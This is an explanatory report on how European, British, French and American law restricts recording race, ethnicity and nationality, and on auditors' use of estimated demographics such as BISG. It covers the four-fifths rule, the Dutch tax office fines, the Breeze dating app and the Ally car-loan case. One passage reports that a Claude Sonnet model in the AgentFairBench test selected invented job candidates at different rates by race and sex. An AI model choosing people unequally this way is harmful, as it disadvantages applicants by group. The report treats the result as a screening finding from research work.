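# Legal limits on collecting race, ethnicity and nationality data, and the use of inferred demographics in audits and research

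## What a discrimination audit needs to know about people

A discrimination audit tests whether a decision process gives different groups different outcomes, or makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The decisions might be a bank's loan approvals, an employer's shortlisting or a benefit office's fraud checks, and people, software or both may make them. Some organisations audit themselves, and regulators, journalists and academics also audit from outside. They all need to know which group each person belongs to, but data on race, ethnicity and nationality is often missing. Data protection law in Europe and the United Kingdom, and credit law in the United States, restrict who may record it, and many organisations that could lawfully record it do not. Auditors and researchers therefore often estimate it, most commonly from names and addresses. Lawyers disagree about when they may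 do so, and statisticians disagree about how far to trust the estimates.

### Rates, gaps and ratios

Suppose an audit finds that a lender approved 800 of 1,000 white applicants (80%) and 600 of 1,000 Black applicants (60%). The gap between those rates, which the technical literature calls the statistical parity difference, is 20 percentage points. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 60/80 or 0.75. With no disparity, the gap would be zero and the ratio one.

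The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions. A lender that approved 4% of white and 3% of Black applicants would also have a ratio of 0.75, but a gap of only one point. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. The original lender refuses 20% of white and 40% of Black applicants, so Black applicants are twice as likely to be refused.

The best-known use of the ratio is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, federal enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The lender's ratio of 0.75 is too low, and it would have to approve 640 Black applicants instead of 600 to pass.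 The rule covers hiring, promotion and similar employment decisions, but auditors also apply it to credit and many other areas.

Under the guidelines, a difference too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test of statistical significance, which divides the gap by its standard error, roughly the amount by which chance alone would move it, and checks whether the result is at least 1.96. For the lender, whose overall approval rate is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.02, and the result is 9.8. A tiny lender that approved 16 of 20 white applicants and 12 of 20 Black applicants would have the same ratio but a result of 1.4, and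 chance could easily produce a gap like that.

The ratio alone does not show this. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, a Claude Sonnet model selected invented job candidates with white male names 50.0% of the time and those with Black female names 64.6% of the time. The ratio of these rates, 0.774, counted as a failure. It was the only failure among 34 comparisons and came from 24 invented profiles, so the researchers treat the ratio as a screening statistic and draw no conclusion about any system in use.

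Approval rates don't show who deserved approval. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) therefore also uses the equal opportunity difference, which compares the groups only among people who merited the favourable decision. Suppose 800 applicants of each race would have repaid their loans, and the lender approved 760 of the white applicants and 560 of the Black applicants. The rates are then 95% and 70%, and the gap widens to 25 points. This measure is harder to calculate because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

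None of these figures is available without the race field. A lender that lacks it knows only that it approved 1,400 of 2,000 applicants, or 70%. That total is consistent with the true rates of 80% and 60%, but also with approving 70% of each group, or every white applicant and 40% of Black applicants.

An auditor who has demographic data must still decide how to group it, because overall figures can hide disparities in particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million real applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored from applicants' performance in online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidance calls for assessing each job separately, and when the researchers did so, 10.6% of the positions they tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants. They could test only 772 of 1,746 positions, because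 they needed at least 30 applicants with a self-reported race and almost 60% of applicants had none on file. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found a similar pattern at Barcelona's public employment agency. Men and women did equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates was 0.786.

### When a disparity is unlawful

Failing the four-fifths rule does not settle whether anyone has broken the law. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, as when a loan officer refuses an applicant for being Black. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke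 Power Co.* in 1971. The employer had required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US employment discrimination law, now sets a three-step test for disparate impact, laid out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

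Under European and British law, whether a disparity is lawful also depends on its justification. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a bank whose AI system tends to give women lower credit scores. The system may still be lawful if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical threshold like the American one, so in Europe a ratio of 0.75 is a reason to investigate but has no fixed legal weight.

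In the United States, the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because holding employers liable for effects alone pushes them to make decisions based on race. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white candidates did best on a promotion exam. The department faced the threat of a disparate-impact claim and acted on race to avoid it, which the Supreme Court held was itself discrimination. The Office objects even to measuring adverse impact. Employers often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it, so in the Office's view the guidelines bring race into nearly every employment decision.

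According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders have replied that decades of Supreme Court decisions treat the two prohibitions as compatible, and that the Office relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. By October 2026 the EEOC had nonetheless sent its proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would not end liability for disparate impact, as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes, because Congress put the three-step test into the statute in 1991. The Office still accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, so even under its narrower reading of the law, someone has to know the applicants' race.

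The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since July, provides that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. If the Bureau is right, the invented lender's ratio of 0.75 does not breach the Act. Refusing people credit because they are Black still breaches it, and an unexplained gap may be the first sign that this is happening.

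### Why deleting the race field is not enough

A lender that never sees an applicant's race can still discriminate by race. Deleting the field stops a model or a loan officer from reading race off the form, but it does much less to prevent unequal outcomes.

Suppose the lender deletes the field and decides by district instead, approving 90% of applications from Northside and 50% from Southside. Three quarters of the white applicants live in Northside, and three quarters of the Black applicants live in Southside. Of 1,000 white applicants, the lender approves 675 from Northside and 125 from Southside, 800 in all. Of 1,000 Black applicants, it approves 225 from Northside and 375 from Southside, 600 in all. The 20-point gap is back, although the lender treats everyone within a district alike. The district may or may not help predict repayment in a way that no less damaging measure could, but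 nobody will ask whether it does until someone has seen the gap.

The ICO calls variables like the district proxies, and uses the term "fairness through unawareness" for the hope that deleting a protected characteristic will remove bias. Its example is a redundancy model that uses working hours, which can act as a proxy for sex in a sector where more women work part-time. Machine learning increases the risk because a model can combine many features, each harmless on its own, into a close substitute for the deleted one. In *Analysing the EU Ai Act’s Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Kgomosotho (2025) explains that past discrimination has made characteristics such as sex and race predictive of later outcomes, so an algorithm built to predict those outcomes will pick up whatever else correlates with those characteristics. He cites a February 2025 finding by the Netherlands Institute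 for Human Rights that Facebook's advertising algorithm unlawfully discriminated against women. Women made up 85–97% of the users who saw advertisements for secretaries, and men made up 96% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics.

Race and ethnicity can enter in the same way. The Dutch education agency, which pays student grants, used an automated system with age, type of education and distance as inputs. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) uses this case to show how such inputs can hide ethnicity, and proposes checking whether the inputs, separately or in combination, can predict it. If they can, they contain information about ethnicity. The check requires some people whose ethnicity is already known. The pymetrics results are a further caution, because those models scored people on how they played games, without demographic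 inputs, and the vendor tried to remove bias from each model.

### Race, ethnicity, nationality and origin

An auditor also has to decide which characteristic to look for, because the common labels mean different things. Race usually means a social category tied to physical appearance, such as Black or white. Ethnicity refers to shared ancestry, language or culture. Nationality here means citizenship, the legal tie between a person and a state. Country of birth records only where a person was born. Migration background is a statistical category. German official statistics have traditionally applied it to people who did not acquire German citizenship at birth, or who have at least one parent who did not.

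A woman born in London to Yoruba parents from Nigeria who later becomes a German citizen is Black by race, Yoruba by ethnicity and German by nationality. Her country of birth is the United Kingdom, and she has a migration background. An audit by nationality would group her with the German majority, and an audit by country of birth would group her with white Britons. If lenders refused her because of her skin colour, neither audit would be likely to detect it.

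Laws draw these distinctions differently. Under the 1978 US guidelines, employers should record Hispanic people, who may be of any race, as a group alongside Black, white, Asian and American Indian people. US credit law lists race, colour and national origin as separate grounds. The UK's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality within race, while Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers racial and ethnic origin without naming nationality. The Barcelona agency held applicants' country of origin, which may help show how migrants fare but not how Roma applicants born in Spain do.

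### Recorded, inferred and missing

An applicant who ticks "Black" on a form gives the lender a recorded attribute. Her Southside address is a proxy, a fact about where she lives that correlates with race. If an auditor uses the address to estimate her race, the result is an inferred attribute. Of the 1,000 applicants from Southside, 750 are Black, so an auditor who knew only her address could assign her a 75% probability of being Black. The auditor could instead label everyone in Southside Black, but that would be wrong for one person in four and would affect the measured gap. An outsider can look for the disparity using the same address that carried it into the lender's decisions.

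Auditors infer demographics because the recorded data are so often missing. Sometimes the law forbids collecting them. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, and US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about these attributes outside mortgage lending. Sometimes the law would allow collection, but companies are cautious. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the European exceptions as narrow, and a company unsure whether it qualifies can easily avoid the risk by not collecting the data.

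Applicants may also decline to answer. The same paper questions whether companies will be comfortable asking, and what happens to a test if too many people refuse. But refusal probably explains less of the missing data than one might expect. In the pymetrics records, 52% of applicants have no gender on file, but only 0.17% chose "prefer not to say". Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, which suggests that many applicants never saw the question. Barcelona's records lack country of origin for 14.5% of entries, for unknown reasons.

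US employers have had more reason than most to ask people about their race and ethnicity. Under the 1978 guidelines, enforcers may infer adverse impact if an employer has not kept the required data and a group is underrepresented in its workforce. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed to abolish the workforce reports (EEO-1 to EEO-6) that employers and other bodies file with it. If the Commission completes its withdrawal of both the guidelines and the reports, American employers will have less reason to ask, and outside auditors may have to estimate race and ethnicity more often.

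## European and British limits on recording race, ethnicity and nationality

An American employer that follows the 1978 guidelines asks applicants for their race and keeps the answers, but a European employer that did the same would probably break the law unless a specific exception applied. The GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving. Both regulate the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, analysing and sharing it. To record ethnicity, an auditor needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6, such as the person's consent or the organisation's legitimate interests, and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing such data. The auditor must also follow the principles in Article 5, which limit how much data an organisation may hold and what it may do with it.

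### The ban and the reasons for it

The ban in Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, covers racial and ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, among others. The article lists ten exceptions, several of which are unrelated to audits, such as those for medical emergencies and public health. Others are more relevant but don't quite fit. A migrants' association may process its own members' data, but it may not pass them to a lender's auditor unless the members consent. Anyone may use data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which might cover an activist who writes openly about being Roma but not a whole pool of loan applicants. The exception for legal claims helps the parties to a dispute, but an auditor is usually still trying to find out whether there are grounds for one.

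The case for the GDPR's ban is that an organisation can't easily discriminate on a characteristic it doesn't know. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes this reading of the GDPR as preventive protection against discrimination. European history supports the argument. Dutch population registers recorded religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. But a lender can still make decisions by district, and the ban can hide the resulting gap between groups. The same paper acknowledges that the ban may be a problem where sensitive data are strictly necessary to detect discriminatory effects, and that recruiters will probably meet the conditions for an exception only rarely.

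### Consent

Under Article 9(2)(a), the ban no longer applies if the applicant explicitly consents to a stated use, unless national law provides that consent cannot lift it. Relying on consent is difficult because people must give it freely. The official notes to the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in explaining a parallel rule for the police, say that silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, and neither does agreement that a person cannot withdraw without suffering for it.

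Job applicants are badly placed to refuse a request for their race or ethnicity, because they may fear that the employer will hold either a blank or their answer against them. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, called it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius raise the same doubt about companies that want to test their AI systems. Consent is more likely to be valid when the person asking has no power over the person answering, as when a university surveys tenants about their landlords.

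Even when consent is valid, relying on it can bias the measurement. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, point out that a company would hold data only on volunteers and could not check whether they resemble everyone else. The invented lender approves 800 of 1,000 white applicants and 600 of 1,000 Black applicants. If it asks for consent after announcing its decisions, and half of the approved applicants agree but only a fifth of the refused ones do, its sample contains 400 approved and 40 refused white applicants (a 91% approval rate) and 300 approved and 80 refused Black applicants (79%). The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white rate rises from 0.75 to 0.87, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. Asking before the decision would remove this distortion, but applicants have most reason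 to worry about answering at that point.

### Exceptions that need a law behind them

The exceptions that would suit an auditor best require separate legal authorisation. Article 9(2)(g) allows processing that is necessary for reasons of "substantial public interest", but only on the basis of EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. A bank therefore cannot rely on its own judgment that its fairness test serves the public. Article 9(2)(b), on employment and social security, likewise requires a law or collective agreement that authorises the processing.

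*De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes how data protection law's ban on processing ethnicity data can stop employers from checking AI hiring systems for ethnic bias. Article 4a of the EU AI Act now provides a legal basis for some of these checks.

Researchers have more freedom to use this data. Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR allows its use for scientific research and statistics where EU or national law provides for it, under conditions set by Article 89. Researchers must collect no more than they need and should use pseudonymised or anonymous data where that is enough for the research. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, but it is still personal data because a separately held key can link the codes back to people. National laws differ in how broadly they allow such research. Germany's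 Federal Data Protection Act, for example, allows research on special category data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A university studying a bank's decisions can claim the research exemption more easily than the bank can, because the bank's routine internal checks may not count as research.

### How much data, and for what

An auditor with a valid exception must still satisfy Article 5, whose principle of data minimisation limits an organisation to the data it needs for its purpose. In an audit, that need depends partly on statistics. If a lender's approval rates are 80% and 60%, the gap in a random sample of 100 people from each group would be about 3.1 standard errors, well past the usual threshold of 1.96, so recording everyone's race would be hard to justify for that purpose alone. If the rates were 70% and 65%, the gap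 in a sample of that size would be only about 0.8 standard errors, and the lender would need roughly 675 people in each group to reach the threshold. An auditor can therefore justify collecting more data to detect a small disparity, or to check each branch separately, than to detect a large and obvious one. The ICO takes a similar view in the UK, saying that if an organisation can show that additional data are genuinely useful for protecting minorities, using them is likely to be appropriate.

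Under purpose limitation, also in Article 5, an organisation may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible if the Article 89 safeguards are in place, so an academic can sometimes use records that an agency gathered for other reasons. The principle also protects people who answer an equality survey, because a lender that collected ethnicity data for an audit may not pass them to its loan officers.

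### Nationality and the Dutch childcare benefits case

Nationality is not on the Article 9 list, so an organisation can record it with an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. Governments and employers need it for routine tasks such as checking work permits, and it is a poor guide to ethnicity. Article 5 still applies, however, and equality law may too. The EU's Race Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, but the Dutch Equal Treatment Act names nationality as a protected ground.

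Processing nationality data can be unlawful even when Article 9 does not apply, as in the Dutch childcare benefits case. The Dutch tax authority pursued parents over suspected fraud, often wrongly, and the scandal brought down the government in early 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had investigated the tax office's use of nationality data. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, the office had processed applicants' dual nationality to assess claims, combat organised fraud and classify applicants by risk in an automated system. Dual nationality has no bearing on a Dutch citizen's claim, and the regulator found the data unnecessary for all three purposes.

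The tax office should have deleted the dual nationality records by January 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in December 2021, which Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) rounds down. The fine was a record at the time. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* explains that the regulator set aside its own policy, which normally limits fines to €1 million per breach. The Tracker's entry lists breaches of the GDPR's Article 5(1)(a), which requires lawful and fair processing, and Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest, but not of Article 9.

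A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* describes a list with no statutory basis, many errors and poor security. An internal investigation found that the office had instructed staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, decided in 2023 that the tax office had indirectly discriminated against three parents, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report.

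The first fine concerned data used in claims, investigations and risk scores. It did not settle whether the tax office could lawfully have kept a small, separate sample of nationality data to test whether its fraud checks disproportionately affected dual nationals. Such a test might have exposed the problem years earlier. It would have needed its own purpose and legal basis, and a barrier between the people running it and those investigating families.

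### What France allows

National constitutions can further limit the collection and use of this data. In 2007 the French parliament passed an immigration law with an article that would have let researchers process data on racial or ethnic origin for studies of diversity, discrimination and integration, if the data protection regulator, the CNIL, authorised them. The Constitutional Council struck the article down that November on the procedural ground that it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. But the Council added that such studies may use objective data and may not rest on ethnic origin or race, because Article 1 of the Constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion.

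The decision chiefly rules out a fixed set of ethnic or racial categories of the kind that British and American forms use, so the common description of it as a ban on ethnic statistics is an overstatement. In its commentary, the Council gave names, geographical origin and earlier nationality as examples of objective data, and accepted that surveys could ask people about their sense of belonging. The national statistics office, INSEE, records the country of birth and nationality of respondents and their parents in several surveys, and since 2025 the census has included an optional question on where people's parents were born. The large *Trajectoires et Origines* survey, which INSEE runs with the demographic institute INED, also asks people whether they have experienced discrimination and why they think it happened, with skin colour among the possible reasons. Its second round, in 2019–2020,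 extended the questions about origin to grandparents.

In 2007, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, recommended that employers be allowed, under certain conditions, to analyse first names and surnames to detect discrimination. It also rejected a national system of ethno-racial categories. French practice thus leaves some room for estimates based on names, but without the self-reported categories that auditors elsewhere would use to check them.

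Birthplace is a workable substitute for race or ethnicity when migration is recent, but it becomes weaker with each generation. A French survey can identify a woman born in London to Nigerian parents and compare her with people whose parents were born in France. It would miss a Black woman whose family has lived in mainland France for four generations, unless she reported discrimination herself. If employers rejected both women because of their skin colour, the published gap would reflect only the first woman's rejection.

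### Equality monitoring in the United Kingdom

British law starts from the same ban but has an exception that auditors can use. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* is one of the national rules that Article 9(2)(g) calls for. It allows an organisation to process data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation where this is necessary to check whether people in different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. The organisation does not need people's consent, though they can still decline to answer. It must almost always have a policy document covering the processing.

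The condition does not apply if the processing is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. People can also require an organisation, by written notice, to stop using their data within a reasonable period. Most importantly for audits, nobody may rely on the condition for measures or decisions about a particular person. A bank may compare approval rates by ethnicity, but it may not use a refused applicant's ethnicity to reconsider her loan.

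The ICO applies the condition to an employer that uses AI to score CVs and suspects that the system marks down applicants from some religious groups because their work histories reflect past exclusion from certain professions. The employer asks a sample of applicants for their religion and compares the scores. The same reasoning would cover ethnicity. The ICO's other example relies on the research exception. A university researcher adds racial labels to an existing set of face images to test whether recognition software works equally well for everyone. The ICO treats the labelling as processing of special category data, even though the researcher does not collect any information directly from the people pictured.

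The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the rules on research but not the equality-monitoring condition. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 84A to 84D, which are similar in substance, have replaced Article 89 in the UK GDPR. Researchers still need safeguards such as pseudonymisation, may not cause substantial damage or distress, and may not use the data for decisions about particular people except in approved medical research. The ICO's *What are the appropriate safeguards?* describes the same restrictions under the old Article 89.

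Other parts of the Act matter more to auditors. The definition of scientific research now covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whoever funds it and whether or not it is commercial. That should help a company that commissions a proper study of its own system, though an ordinary compliance check may still fall outside the definition. The Act also treats research and statistics as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. This does not apply to data collected by consent, so a university that wants to reuse a consent-based staff survey will generally need to ask staff for consent again. With Parliament's approval, ministers can now add special categories, which could in theory include nationality, but they cannot remove race or any other existing category.

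British employers are allowed to record ethnicity and may soon have to report on it. The UK government's *Consultation on mandatory ethnicity and disability pay gap reporting* (2026) responds to comments on a plan to make employers report differences in pay between ethnic groups. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2026), the government published indicative clauses in March 2026 instead of a draft bill. Employers need ethnicity data to calculate these pay gaps, so such a law would give British employers a reason to ask for it that American employers may soon lose.

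### A dating app that suspected itself

Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 monthly users, faced both sides of this problem. It shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, chosen by an algorithm that uses profile texts and past likes to estimate how likely a match is. The algorithm has no access to photographs, and Breeze does not ask about ethnicity.

Some users of the dating app Breeze said in a survey that their suggested matches lacked ethnic diversity. Breeze then checked the app and concluded that it was probably less likely to show dark-skinned users. Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI* quotes a data analyst at the company who suspected that the algorithm was reinforcing human prejudice. Breeze theorized that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity and that most of its users were light-skinned, so dark-skinned users received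 fewer likes and the algorithm showed them less.

Such a system can quickly turn small differences in preference into large differences in how often profiles are shown. If a user would like one profile 10% of the time and another 9% of the time, an algorithm that always picks the likeliest match shows the first and never the second. Computer scientists call this tendency to over-promote what is already popular "popularity bias".

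Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust the algorithm, and whether doing so would unlawfully favour dark-skinned users. In an advisory decision in September 2023, the Institute held that users are free to prefer whom they like, but that Breeze may not amplify those preferences. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity or skin colour. It did find indirect discrimination, because an apparently neutral system showed dark-skinned users less often and Breeze had offered no justification. The Institute concluded that Breeze was obliged to prevent this effect. Doing so would not be positive discrimination, which Dutch law permits only in proportion to its aim, because the changes would give dark-skinned users a more equal position without privileging them.

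De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree that repairing a biased system should not count as positive discrimination, but they note that the decision was based on little evidence. The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions, and nobody presented a statistical test. Breeze might also have had a defence if its algorithm was an appropriate and necessary way to match people, but the Institute did not address that question.

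It also isn't obvious what a test should measure. Equal average exposure for each group is a simple standard, but one group might find partners quickly and leave the app, so its profiles would appear less often without any harm to its members. Comparing only equally active users would avoid that problem, but people may become inactive because the app rarely shows them. Giving each group exposure in proportion to its popularity would build users' preferences into the standard of fairness.

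All of these measures require data on users' ethnicity or skin colour. Breeze therefore had a duty to remove a disparity that Article 9 in principle prevented it from measuring. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think relying on consent would probably not be enough, because it would not produce a representative sample, and they find none of the GDPR's other exceptions suitable. The AI Act's original exception for correcting bias applied only to high-risk systems, which do not include dating apps.

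De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius propose that Breeze address the likely cause instead by limiting popularity bias. It could, for example, give priority to users whom the algorithm expects to match rarely, or make every recommendation mutual so that each active user appears a minimum number of times. These ideas still need testing in dating apps. Breeze could also make changes outside the algorithm. It originally arranged dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims, and it now lets users choose the place. They also see some advantage in working without a target, since a company may improve the number it measures without reducing the harm. However, Breeze would not know whether its changes had worked. It could ask users again whether their suggestions seem more diverse, but their answers would not show how often the app displays each group.

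## United States rules on asking for race and on estimating it

Data protection law kept Breeze from measuring how its algorithm affected dark-skinned users. An anti-discrimination law has created a similar obstacle for American lenders since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a bank that offers car loans, credit cards or personal loans generally may not ask applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011.

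The ban on asking about race does not mention estimating it. A separate provision forbids lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits it, so a lender that estimates race to test its credit decisions may not use the estimates to make them.

### Why lenders may not ask

The Board's reason for the ban was that lenders are less likely to misuse information they do not have, according to *Fair Lending* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office. When the Board wrote the ban, many people applied for credit in person, and a race box on the form would have shown the answer to the person deciding. The ban also spares honest lenders some suspicion. The CFPB made a related point in 2026 about questions on marital status, age and income from public assistance. It regards such a question, even one asked for a neutral purpose, as direct evidence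 that the lender may have considered the answer.

According to GAO, critics argued that the ban also stops researchers and regulators from finding discrimination. GAO reported that most studies suggested discrimination might play a role in some kinds of non-mortgage lending, but that poor data made the question hard to settle. Some of the best evidence concerned small businesses, because the Federal Reserve surveyed their owners itself. Nobody had comparable records for car loans and credit cards, so neither side could easily show whether the ban was reducing discrimination or hiding it.

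The Federal Reserve Board reconsidered the ban on asking credit applicants their race around the time it revised Regulation B in 2003. It had proposed letting lenders collect the data voluntarily, but it kept the ban and allowed an exception for self-tests. Under this exception, a lender may ask applicants their race to check its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It must tell them why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or their refusal.

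Congress encouraged self-tests in 1996 by making their results privileged, so regulators and claimants generally cannot obtain them. The privilege holds only if the lender takes corrective action when it finds a likely violation. It covers tests that create new information, such as sending trained testers to apply for loans, but not analysis of existing loan files. It therefore does not protect the results when a lender estimates race from the names and addresses in its files. Asking applicants for their race is covered, but the lender must persuade enough of them to answer.

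### Where lenders must ask

The rule for mortgages is the opposite. In 1989, Congress amended the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, the main American law on collecting demographic data directly, to make lenders report applicants' race and sex. Most mortgage lenders must now ask for race, ethnicity and sex and send the answers to the government, which publishes the data with some details removed. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record what it infers from their appearance or surname.

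Much of what researchers know about the accuracy of race estimates comes from comparing them with the race recorded in mortgage data. In 2009 GAO suggested that Congress consider collecting more data on both mortgage and nonmortgage lending. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added fields to the mortgage disclosures and required lenders to collect data on small-business loans, but it left in place the ban on asking applicants their race for most other credit.

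Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to ask small businesses that apply for credit whether women or minorities own them, and to record the race, sex and ethnicity of the principal owners. The owners may refuse to answer. Where feasible, the lender must keep the answers from the staff who decide on the loan. A lawful Dutch test of fraud checks would have needed a similar barrier.

Lenders have not yet had to comply with Section 1071, which Congress passed sixteen years ago. The CFPB issued a rule in 2023, but legal challenges and postponed deadlines kept it from taking effect, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026). Its replacement, the CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026, and lenders must comply from 1 January 2028. The new rule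 covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 small business loans a year, up from 100, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). It also excludes farm loans, merchant cash advances and loans of $1,000 or less.

The replacement rule drops many of the fields that the Bureau had added at its own discretion, but larger lenders will still have to ask for owners' race, sex and ethnicity because Congress listed those fields in the statute. Auditors will gain recorded data on loans from large lenders but little or none on loans from small ones, where owners are more likely to deal with a loan officer who knows them.

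### The Bureau's estimates and the Ally case

Regulators still had to enforce the Act in markets where lenders could not ask applicants their race, so they estimated it. The CFPB used BISG, which estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each group from the racial make-up of people with the same surname and of the applicant's neighbourhood. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had developed the method to study health care. The Bureau tested its version on mortgage applications that recorded race, found it more accurate than surnames or addresses alone, and published it in 2014.

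The best-known case concerned Ally, one of the largest American car lenders. When a buyer gets a loan through a dealer, the lender quotes the dealer an interest rate based on the buyer's credit risk, and the dealer may add a markup and keep some of the extra interest. In December 2013 the Bureau and the Justice Department alleged that Ally's policy of leaving markups to dealers had made about 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers pay more than similar white borrowers. They estimated an average gap of 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers and smaller gaps for the other groups, which came to roughly $200 to $300 over the life of a loan. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty. Nobody had asked the borrowers their race, so the number of people harmed and the size of the gaps were both based on estimates of it.

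Settlements with Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee attacked the method in a 2015 report, calling it "junk science" in the title. Critics argued that BISG mislabels many people and that its errors inflate gaps, because where people live is related to their income and local dealers as well as their race. A 2014 study for a lenders' trade association, the American Financial Services Association, found that regressions with estimated race overstated disparities in mortgage data. Critics also objected that Ally had a strong reason to settle because it needed the Federal Reserve's approval to keep some of its businesses, and that some white borrowers could receive money because estimates were used to decide whom to pay.

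Defenders replied that the Bureau was measuring averages across hundreds of thousands of loans, which can be roughly right even if many individual guesses are wrong. The markup was also a better thing to test than the full interest rate, because the rate the lender quoted to the dealer already reflected the buyer's credit risk. Since the government had forbidden lenders to ask about race, rejecting estimates would have left the Act very hard to enforce in car lending without direct evidence of intent.

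*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reviews studies in which estimated race overstated disparities and others, including one on loan approvals, in which it understated them. The trade association was right that the method can overstate harm, but its finding doesn't establish that the Ally figures were too high. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as diagnostic. On that view, the estimates were a good reason to investigate Ally but a much weaker basis for calculating what it owed. All four lenders settled, so no court decided in these cases whether the estimates would have sufficed at trial.

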